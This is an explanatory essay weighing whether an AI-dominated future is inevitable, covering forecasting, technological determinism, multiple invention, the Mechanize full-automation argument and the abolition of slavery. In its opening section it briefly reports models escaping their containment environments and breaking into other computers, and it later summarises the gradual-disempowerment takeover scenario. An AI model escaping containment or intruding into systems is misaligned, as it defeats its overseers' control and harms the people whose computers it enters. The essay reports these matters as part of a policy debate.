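# Is an AI-dominated future inevitable, or does it depend on political and economic choices?

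## What it means to call an AI future inevitable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning. Several companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some also aim to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Many people who build AI systems, and many who fear them, expect an AI-dominated future, in which AI systems do most economically valuable work and people no longer make most important decisions. Many of them also say that nobody can prevent this future.

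Others think the outcome depends on what governments, companies and voters do. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued in an interview for the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) lists the usual forms of the opposite view: AI is already here, it is indispensable, and people who doubt it harm themselves. He regards this view as the newest version of an old belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started work on it. He adds that companies selling AI gain when customers think they have no choice. That incentive is a reason to check the claim that AI dominance is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

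An outcome is inevitable if it will happen within a stated period no matter what any realistic actor decides. It is contingent if it depends on choices or events that could realistically go differently. Both definitions depend on what counts as realistic, and much of the disagreement about AI is over that question.

The software engineer Fernando Borretti wrote in *On Inevitability* (2026) that in five years AI went from systems that could barely string a sentence together to autonomous cybercrime. Until about 2023, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly trained larger models on more text. From 2022 they also trained models to follow instructions and give answers that human raters preferred. Next they added machine-written training data and trained models to reason before answering. Most of the effort has since gone into reinforcement learning,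 in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Some of the resulting models have escaped the environments meant to contain them and broken into other computers. Borretti estimates that pushing the frontier a little further now costs hundreds of billions of dollars. As of December 2026, this is not yet an AI-dominated future, since people still do most paid work and make the main decisions in governments and companies.

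### Three claims under one word

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of three things. The existence claim is that someone will eventually build AGI or superintelligence. The timing claim is that this will happen soon, within years or a couple of decades. The displacement claim is that people will lose their economic and political role because of how they use the technology. Only the displacement claim describes an AI-dominated future, and a person can reject it while believing that AGI is coming soon.

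Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the evidence for the existence claim comes mostly from biology and physics. Evolution, which cannot plan ahead or easily backtrack, produced the brain, so engineers can probably build something that does the same work faster and more cheaply. Borretti finds this reasonable, even though he argues against inevitability in his essay. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn disagreed, holding that intelligence may belong only to biological creatures, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts. Their objection matters less here because a machine that did all of an accountant's work without understanding any of it would still take the accountant's job.

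The displacement claim rests on evidence about institutions. Its most developed version is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. As the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) summarizes it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI first replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. Meanwhile, machine-made content comes to steer culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation. This can happen without any machine seizing power. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and at some point nobody can reverse the change.

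Jedlička objects that every feedback in the story pushes in the same direction. Nobody in it strikes, founds a party or passes a law that slows the process down, and he finds this passivity implausible given how societies have responded to earlier technologies. He is right that the model should include opposition. But including it shows only that other outcomes are possible, because the opposition might still lose.

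Eisikovits gives a small example of people changing how they use a technology. For about fifteen years, smartphones and social media looked like a fixed part of life. Then worry grew about teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the United States began to ban phones. The technology remained, but people changed their minds about where children may use it. This counts against the idea that use follows automatically from invention, but it is an easy case. A school that bans phones loses little to a neighbouring school that allows them, whereas a firm that refuses a cheaper way of working may lose its customers.

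### Why the word needs a date

Without a date, "inevitable" covers the whole future, and almost anything happens given enough time. Borretti points out that human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. He proposes writing "n-inevitable" instead, meaning inevitable within n years. If someone says that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable, others can dispute the claim and eventually check it. Anything 5-inevitable is also 50-inevitable, but the reverse does not hold, so evidence for a fifty-year claim may not support a five-year one. Borretti rejects both the AGI claim and the superintelligence claim, mainly because so few companies can build frontier AI.

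Calling an AI future inevitable without giving a date also invites a fallacy. Even if people are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, it does not follow that anyone should build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this inference to reasoning that since one will die someday, one may as well die now. The inference works only if delay is worthless, and most people would put a high value on a delay of a century, or even of twenty years.

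An executive may make a similar but more careful argument that superintelligence is coming anyway, so a responsible company had better build it first. The executive avoids the same mistake by adding a premise that if this company holds back, another will get there at about the same time. That premise gives the conclusion some force, but it is a claim about what rivals can and will do in the next few years, and no fact about the distant future supports it.

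Forecasters who named dates have a mixed record. Fisher and Severini report that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, underestimated the spread of the internet. In the early 2000s he fitted a levelling-off curve to it and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now above 90 per cent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from surveys of experts that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini object that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and that people who consider AGI a serious prospect are more likely to answer such a survey. The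 forecast may still be right, but a survey with that sample is weak evidence for it.

A confident forecast can fall well short of a claim of inevitability. Even people who expect AI to arrive fast and end badly tend not to call it certain within a given period. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in spring 2025, describes a very rapid path to superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, commented on it that same spring. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* said that nobody associated with the scenario put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95 per cent, and its author thought that most of them were well below 90. Those estimates are no guide to what the same people think now.

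### The technological completion conjecture

The best-known argument for the existence claim is the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

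The argument for inevitability is that research priorities affect the order of discoveries more than which discoveries are eventually made. A government that moves research money from one field to another will get some capabilities sooner and others later. Meanwhile, instruments and general understanding keep improving, so the neglected work gets easier every decade, until very little effort is enough to finish it or someone reaches the same capability by another route.

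Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though science continues. The second could happen through restraint, a deliberate decision not to build, spread or use something feasible and tempting. But restraint would have to last forever to refute the conjecture, which is far harder than lasting thirty or fifty years. One can also accept the conjecture but deny its condition, by expecting research to stop before the list is complete.

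The conjecture doesn't support the timing claim because it includes no date, and Bostrom grants that funding can speed up or delay a capability. It doesn't support the displacement claim either, because, he writes, having a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The results depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on law and culture, on the choices of individuals and institutions, and on luck. So a person could believe that superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually and still consistently work to delay it or to change the laws under which it arrives.

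### Strong and weak technological determinism

Many claims of inevitability rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In the strong form, as Jedlička defines it, technology follows this internal logic and dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has more influence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is among the strongest determinists. He argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but that its successor improves even faster, so overall progress stays exponential. According to Fisher and Severini, he extends this curve back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. They distinguish his certainty from Bostrom's view that the transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence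 is feasible.

A milder version appears in company leaders' writing. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays by heads of AI companies and finds that they present AGI as the next in a series of historical ages and leave out the recent investment decisions. It points to the phrase "it worked", where the writer might have said "we bet that it would work". One of the essays, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes AI as a way for humanity to get more quickly to where it was already going. Such wording shows how an author wants readers to see the matter, but it is poor evidence either way on whether the technology would have come without the bet.

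A better argument for determinism rests on competition between states and between firms. Those that reject a useful technology lose wars or customers to those that adopt it, so the survivors end up alike, whatever each would have preferred. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge brought competition into the AI debate in 1993, when he argued that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, have since made a similar case for full automation. This argument depends on conditions that one can examine. It weakens where rivals can make an agreement and check that others keep it, or where the technology gives less of an advantage than its promoters expect. It also works better over centuries than over a decade, because states and firms that choose wrongly do not fail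 at once.

Jedlička argues against determinism by citing the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door. People open the door when they invent something, and people decide whether to walk through it. Those who want to use a technology can also pay others to invent it, as armies have often done. The comparison is a useful corrective to determinism, but it doesn't address the argument from competition, which is that one person's refusal to use a technology doesn't stop others from using it.

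### Degrees of contingency

Contingency comes in degrees. In *Historical contingency*, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) proposed that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016), a study of how historians explain science, describes the same idea in terms of paths from a given moment, which may spread apart or come back together.

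His example is the attempt on the life of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, which the Archduke could have survived. If his survival would have prevented the First World War, the war depended on a few shots, but if another crisis would have started it anyway, the war was inevitable in the sense that matters to a historian. Both accounts are consistent with physics. Even if every event had a prior cause, the war could still have been contingent, in the sense that a slightly different morning would have led to a very different decade.

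AI outcomes can likewise depend on events of very different sizes. Some may depend on one person, such as a founder or a minister. Others depend on one government's policy. Some may be impossible to change without worldwide agreement, because too many countries could go ahead alone.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to put numbers on this. Take some state of the world and an event that affects how long it lasts. Let T be the time it lasts given the event, and ΔT the part of that time which it owes to the event. Then

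Contingency = ΔT / T

When the event only prolongs the state, contingency ranges from 0, if the event makes no difference, to 1, if the state would not have existed without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world would go 10 more years without superintelligence if nobody intervened, and 40 years under a treaty. The treaty accounts for 30 of the 40 years, a contingency of 0.75. If instead one company gives up and superintelligence arrives three months later, that decision accounts for a quarter of a year out of 10.25, a contingency of about 0.02. When the outcome is uncertain, the calculation uses expected durations. A treaty with an even chance of holding, and no effect if it fails, gives an expected 25 years and accounts for 15 of them, a contingency of 0.6.

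The arithmetic is simple, but the 10, the number of years that would have passed with no treaty, is hard to estimate. Still, the same outcome can depend heavily on a treaty and hardly at all on one company, so it makes little sense to call it contingent or inevitable without naming the event it might depend on.

Whether an outcome is inevitable depends on which choices count as realistic. Suppose only a worldwide agreement could prevent superintelligence within twenty years. Superintelligence is then 20-inevitable for someone who thinks such an agreement is unrealistic, and contingent for someone who thinks it is difficult but achievable. The two may agree on every technical point and disagree only about what is politically possible.

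A contingent outcome can also become fixed over time. Bouterse notes that, if the history of science is contingent, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because scientists had already passed many of the points where it could have gone differently. Similarly, an outcome that a single law could change this year may take a treaty to change in ten years.

### Prediction and powerlessness

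Someone can predict an outcome and still believe that people could change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) defines fatalism as the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. Forecasters need not believe this. Bostrom observes that we may not know where a traveller will be after an hour but still be sure that she will reach her destination after five. She could still turn round, but the forecast is good because she does not want to.

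An ancient puzzle called the idle argument says that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor cannot help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because of the doctor's visit, which is fated too. His reply also applies to AI forecasts. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 90 per cent chance within twenty years has already made a guess about how governments will behave, and may have guessed that they will do very little. A citizen who concludes from that number that lobbying is useless has mistaken an assumption of the forecast for a finding. Anyone with a decision to make will find more use in what Bostrom calls conditional predictions, which take the form "if x is done, y will result".

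Forecasts about people can also change what people do. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, an investor who thinks AGI is certain may fund the data centres that bring it closer. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. Borretti complains that many AI safety researchers take superintelligence as given, so they look only for ways to make it go well and never consider stopping it.

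The effect can also go the other way. Jedlička expects that the approach of very advanced AI, or belief in its approach, could set off conflict and mass opposition that change its course before the technology arrives. Even where belief speeds AI up, disbelief would not necessarily halt it. Merton's bank was sound and failed because of a rumour, but firms will have a reason to build AI if it pays as well as its builders expect, whether or not anyone calls it inevitable.

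## The argument that full automation will come whatever anyone decides

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue directly that full automation is inevitable. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. They deny that developers have a real choice between building tools that help people do their jobs and building agents, AI systems that do whole jobs by themselves. They think agents will be so much more useful than tools that someone is bound to build them, so a developer can only decide whether to do it now or let others do it later. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can obstruct but cannot keep from reaching the bottom.

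They don't say when full automation will come. They accept that bans and regulation can delay a technology, so full automation could be inevitable in their sense and still be fifty years away. Their conclusion also covers only part of an AI-dominated future, because they argue that machines will do virtually all jobs but not that people will stop making the important decisions.

### The argument step by step

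The argument rests on four premises:

1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist.
2. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions, because there is often only one efficient method.
3. Attempts to stop a technology fail if it gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
4. AI that replaces workers gives such an advantage over AI that only assists them.

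The founders cite inventions that different people made at about the same time to show that inventions follow their prerequisites. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The founders also infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

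Their main example of convergence is the similarity between the Spanish and the Aztecs when they met in 1519. The two civilizations had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. The founders see the same pattern in evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as squid and octopuses.

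The founders then list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years. Nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples, but they answer that nuclear power has cheap substitutes and that cloning would take many decades to pay off.

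Finally, the founders compare a person using a better vacuum cleaner with a robot that cleans rooms alone. The person still has to be there, so the number of workers limits how many rooms can be cleaned. Robots remove that limit, because a factory can make a thousand of them. The founders think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

### A century of similar predictions

Henry Adams proposed a Law of Acceleration in 1904, five years before he made his forecast for 2025. He later extended it to thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a body in motion. The modern version of the idea is the technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. Fisher and Severini report that the mathematician John von Neumann is said to have raised the idea in conversation, and that a colleague published the remark in 1958.

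In 1983 Vernor Vinge published the first statement that the singularity was inevitable. He was less sure of the technical process that would lead to it, which he called unimportant. The founders make the same point with their stream, which can take different routes to the same destination. In 1993 Vinge named three causes: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion in which machines design better machines, and the human desire to get ahead of rivals. Ray Kurzweil, who called the singularity humanity's "destiny", relied mainly on acceleration. He generalized from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to a "Law of Accelerating Returns" covering all technology.

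Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, turned the prediction into a goal. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He argued that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that life, markets and intelligence are such systems, and that people should therefore help them grow faster. The last step doesn't follow from the others, because people can have good reason to resist what physics favours, as they do when they repair decaying buildings.

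Barnett and colleagues also want to speed up automation, but they argue for that separately, citing medical cures and material abundance. They don't fit a curve to past progress either. Their case for inevitability depends mostly on competition, the cause that Vinge added last, so the failure of Adams's forecast doesn't count against it. But their forecast is harder to test because it has no date and so can't fail the way Adams's did.

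### How often people invent the same thing

Sociologists began counting parallel inventions long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for every case they could find between 1420 and 1901. At least six men, for example, claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway had not become inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

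The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 261 cases of multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on how common multiple discovery is, but their premise mentions only prerequisites, not researchers' attention. The difference matters because governments and investors strongly influence what researchers pay attention to.

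A list of examples shows that multiple discovery happens but not how often, since nobody has counted the inventions that only one person made. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to measure how often it happens in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's list of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found at least one other plausible attempt for 105 of them (55 per cent) and at least one other success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent).

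The larger figure includes people who only described a workable idea. Julius Lilienfeld, for instance, filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, although he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time. Potter tried to leave out plain copying, so Thomas Hancock does not count as a second inventor of vulcanized rubber, because he apparently started by studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter's figures are high, but the legal scholar Mark Lemley goes much further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, claiming that two or more teams independently produced almost all significant new technologies.

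Independent discovery is far less common in ordinary research. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to measure it in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a common database, the figure for 1999 to 2017 was 2.9 per cent. Disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of successful American patent applications.

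Clancy uses such rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If p is the chance in any year that someone else publishes the idea, then

Chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years = (1 − p)^20

If p is 2 or 3 per cent, the chance that the idea remains unpublished for two decades is 67 or 54 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, as Clancy suggests for important ideas, the chance falls to 12 per cent. The formula keeps p the same from year to year, which may well be wrong, but it shows how much the result depends on the number of people looking.

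More people do look for things they expect to matter. The most popular group of related proteins in the biology data drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found a similar imbalance in more than 40 million journal articles. It treated papers as parallel discoveries if they had independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new work in place of the old. The results support Merton's view that discoveries depend more on historical context than on individual genius. But a few ideas attract very many parallel discoveries, which conflicts with Merton's model of independent chance events. The method can also overcount parallel discoveries, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery.

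Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of individual discoverers, but many smaller discoveries would not. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody sees in advance. AI that can do people's jobs is among the least at risk, because large companies and governments have openly pursued it for years. If one company gave up, others would very probably build it, so the founders' premise about prerequisites is well supported for this invention.

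### What the counts cannot show

These counts leave out feasible inventions that nobody made, and Potter's source lists only inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history. The 55 per cent figure therefore estimates how often more than one person came up with the same successful and important invention. It does not measure the share of feasible inventions that people never make.

Hindsight also makes it easy to pick cases with short delays. In another article, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter discusses the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The science and technology it needed had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, and Potter suspects that such long waits are common. The two-year gap before GPT-4 is only one case, so it cannot show that gaps are usually short.

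Multiple discovery has a more serious limitation as evidence about timing. Gray's telephone shows that if Bell had given up, people would have had telephones at about the same time. But both men were free to work, so their example can't show what would have happened if every government had banned telephone research. Similarly, the evidence suggests that one AI company's withdrawal would cause little delay, but it can't show how much delay a rule binding all AI companies would cause.

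The order of inventions is also less fixed than the founders suggest. They describe technology as a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones. In the computer game Civilization, which has such a tree, players must unlock prerequisites first, but they choose which branch to pursue. Real dependencies leave similar freedom. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could make telescopes, but that doesn't determine whether defences against computer attacks are developed before or after new ways of attacking.

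When researchers lose contact, they tend to move towards different subjects. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers on the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that American mathematicians had hardly studied. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind that Soviet researchers had studied in depth. These cases count against the founders' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, although they concern specialized research more than inventions that everyone wants.

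Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, published a detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, about three weeks after the essay appeared. He names the founders' view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. His best historical example is the wheel, which the founders list among the inventions that separate civilizations each made. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but used no carts, and the Maya built a straight paved road more than sixty miles long without having wheeled vehicles. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs rather than pull carts. Whatever the explanation, the wheel existed in Mexico for centuries without the use that seems obvious to later generations.

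Drago also points to choices in the recent history of AI. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret. Donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. They probably did bring it closer, but "decades" is doubtful. He doesn't estimate how soon another group would have done the same, and the evidence on sought-after inventions suggests the wait would have been shorter.

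### Rivalry as a selection process

The founders need competition to explain why everyone must accept a technology, since prerequisites explain only why someone can build it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, worked out this mechanism in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. States and firms try different technologies and ways of organizing themselves. Their rivals either copy whatever brings wealth or military power or lose ground to those who have it.

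Under Dafoe's theory, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) summarizes it, people can make uncompetitive choices for a time, but competition constrains the outcome on a large scale. The theory fits the history of the wheel better than Drago's account or the founders' does. A society could manage without carts while its neighbours had none, but it lost that freedom when it met rivals who had them.

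Competitive pressure to automate is no reason to welcome full automation, because competition rewards whatever works against rivals. The Kulveit paper quotes a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." MacInnes and colleagues argue that an apparently beneficial invention can leave people worse off if it makes unequal societies more competitive. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by saying that we should be glad of full automation, but they need other arguments for that, since the pressure they describe would also spread a harmful technology.

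The pressure to adopt a technology is stronger when its advantage is larger and comes sooner, so the founders limit their claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this limit makes the claim impossible to refute, because whenever people decline a technology, the claim's defenders can say that the advantage was too small. He is partly right. The founders do give an independent reason to think that cloning's advantage is slow to arrive, since a cloned child takes decades to grow up. But they offer no way to measure a technology's advantage in advance, so nobody can check the claim against a fair sample of cases.

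The failed controls in the essay are not a representative sample, because the essay omits controls that succeeded and controls on things that are very expensive to make, as frontier AI is now. Printing presses, factory machines and encryption software already existed when governments tried to contain them, and a single smuggler or programmer could spread the knowledge. These examples show that one government has trouble containing a cheap and useful technology that others want.

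Rivalry also affects what people invent. Jedlička describes how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, led the United States to spend heavily on sciences with military potential. That spending helped create the computing industry from which today's AI came. China now puts large state resources into AI, partly for military ends. Jedlička also cites Alex Roland's argument that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. Both points can be true, because governments chose to spend the money but fear of rivals made that choice much easier. Governments have sometimes escaped such pressure by agreeing to shared limits, as the nuclear powers partly did.

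### Assisting workers or replacing them

The founders' case against assistive tools depends mainly on the comparison of the vacuum cleaner and the robot. The comparison shows that automation can expand faster than a human workforce, but not that a robot will cost less than a human cleaner, and the argument needs something like that to be true in virtually every job. Some customers may also want a human teacher or nurse, and a law may require a person to approve a decision. Competition would have to overcome such preferences and laws before nearly all jobs disappeared.

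The founders say that a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. That is plausible, but few people propose refusing AI altogether. A more realistic alternative is a country that uses agents for some work, assistive tools for other work, and laws to keep people in certain roles. The founders would have to show that such a country would fall overwhelmingly behind a fully automated one, but they do not estimate the gap. It might be large if automated research made whole economies grow much faster, or small if land, energy or public consent limited growth in both countries.

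Drago thinks assistive AI could stay competitive if enough people invested in it early. He relies on differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others. His main example is solar power. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and subsidies supported solar power until mass production made it cheap. This example weakens the founders' claim that nuclear power is easy to restrict because other energy sources exist, since whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people have paid to develop. The economist Daron Acemoglu has long made a related argument, that policy can influence whether inventors build technology that replaces workers or assists them.

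Drago expects a large market for AI that keeps people employable, because workers threatened by automation will pay for it. He adds that individual customers outnumber companies, so makers of assistive tools could learn and improve faster. He proposes AI systems that are trained on one person's knowledge and act in that person's interest, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and very capable systems for narrow tasks.

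The plan's weak point is that employers usually decide whether to hire a person with a tool or buy an agent, and they have more to spend than workers who fear for their jobs. Drago also relied on the poor performance of agents in 2025, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He admits that he cannot guarantee success, and that the incentives to build assistive tools will weaken once many people have lost their jobs. His reply shows that the founders haven't ruled out an alternative, but not that it would win.

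Both sides have a commercial interest, though that does not make either argument wrong. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data meant to enable "the full automation of the economy", according to its launch announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. The founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago's company is building the personal AI systems he recommends.

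Drago sees a contradiction in recruiting people to bring about the inevitable, and compares the founders to Marx, who predicted revolution as a law of history and also called for it. But there is no contradiction. The founders say people can hasten full automation, and an outcome can be certain because many people will work for it, just as Chrysippus's patient may recover because he calls the doctor.

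A stronger objection comes from one of the founders. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argued that AI able to do every job could push pay below what a person needs to live, even though earlier automation on the whole raised pay. If companies can add AI workers faster than they can add the machines, land and energy that all work requires, each human worker becomes less valuable. In a passage that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance of wages falling that far at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

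Mechanize has since argued that people would live well anyway. It expects governments to share the gains from automation widely, because rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale even though many wealthy people would prefer that they did not. Drago answers that governments living off oil have often neglected their citizens, whose work they do not need. Keller, who also accepts a form of technological determinism, likewise doubts in *Water Above the Ocean* that people without valuable work could rely on the kindness of rulers or on their own political power.

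The founders have good reason to expect that someone will build agents that can replace many workers, and that firms will face pressure to use them. They have not shown that this pressure must eliminate nearly all jobs in every country, or will do so within any stated period. Their optimism about what would then happen to people without jobs depends on taxes and welfare programmes, which governments can change.

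## The abolition of slavery as a historical analogy

Barnett and colleagues hold that nobody can stop a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic advantage. Some critics cite the abolition of slavery as a counterexample. Slavery was thousands of years old, it made slaveholders rich, and most people expected it to last, yet political action ended it. They argue that if people could give up slavery, they can also stop machines from taking over all their work.

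*The AI Takeover, or Lack Thereof*, an essay in the student paper *The Michigan Review*, argues that slavery and automation serve the same economic purpose of getting work done quickly and cheaply, and that defenders of both say anyone who refuses will fall behind. According to the essay, slavery still made economic sense in 1860 and ended because "people made it stop". The essay accepts that knowledge will keep growing, and denies only that people must use everything they learn to do. The analogy therefore bears on the displacement claim, that people will lose their economic and political role, but hardly at all on whether someone will build AGI.

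In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition came mainly from a change in moral attitudes that might not have happened, so nobody should assume that values improve as technology does. He also thinks values can still change but may soon become fixed. According to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, he follows his long discussion of abolition with a chapter on how AGI might bear on this.

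### How permanent slavery looked

The historian Christopher Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that slavery was the norm in human history. Greeks and Romans held slaves, traders took captives across the Sahara, and Vikings raided for them around the North Sea. Philosophers and jurists often admitted that slavery was against nature but found reasons to allow it. Critics usually attacked one practice at a time. In sixteenth-century Spain, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled throughout this history, but before the eighteenth century nobody organized a lasting movement against slavery itself.

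According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), most Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade in the 1770s considered it unalterable. The trade was still growing and peaked in the 1780s. Critics had one small opening in English law, the 1772 Somerset ruling that slaveholders could not force slaves to leave England. Many people took this to mean that English law did not recognize slavery, but the ruling changed nothing in the colonies, where nearly all of Britain's slaves lived.

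In the United States, slavery was at its most valuable just before it ended. Sutch, in *Slave prices, value of the slave stock*, gives these figures:

| Year | Prime male field hand, New Orleans | Average slave | All slaves | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | $810 | $273 | $577 million | 2.0 million |
| 1840 | $1,020 | $377 | $997 million | 2.5 million |
| 1850 | $1,100 | $377 | $1,286 million | 3.2 million |
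| 1860 | $1,800 | $778 | $3,059 million | 4.0 million |

The Michigan Review essay gives $800 as the price of an enslaved young man in 1860, but that was roughly the average for all slaves, including infants and the old. A young man in New Orleans cost between about $1,450 and $1,800, depending on the estimate. The higher price helps the essay's argument, because slave prices reflected what buyers expected of the future. Williamson and Cain explain that a buyer paid for the work he expected from a person over a lifetime, minus the cost of upkeep. Someone who paid $1,800 for a twenty-year-old man was therefore counting on slavery still being legal in 1880.

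Cotton explains most of the rise. American output grew from 2 million bales a year in the mid-1840s to 4 million on the eve of the Civil War, according to Macmillan's *Cotton Production and Producers, 1800–1860*. American Heritage reports that cotton made up 58 per cent of American exports in 1860. *Emancipation and Empire* (Beckert, 2004) found that the United States supplied 77 per cent of the cotton Britain used in the late 1850s, and between a fifth and a quarter of the people in England were thought to live off the cotton industry.

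### Whether slavery was dying anyway

The analogy would fail if slavery had already become unprofitable, since ending an unprofitable practice takes little political effort. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that this is what happened in the British Caribbean. According to the New York Review of Books, he held that profits from slavery paid for much of Britain's Industrial Revolution, but that the sugar colonies went into permanent decline after the American War of Independence. Their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and they produced more sugar than their protected British market could absorb, so British industry no longer needed them. Williams wrote that "Overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation."

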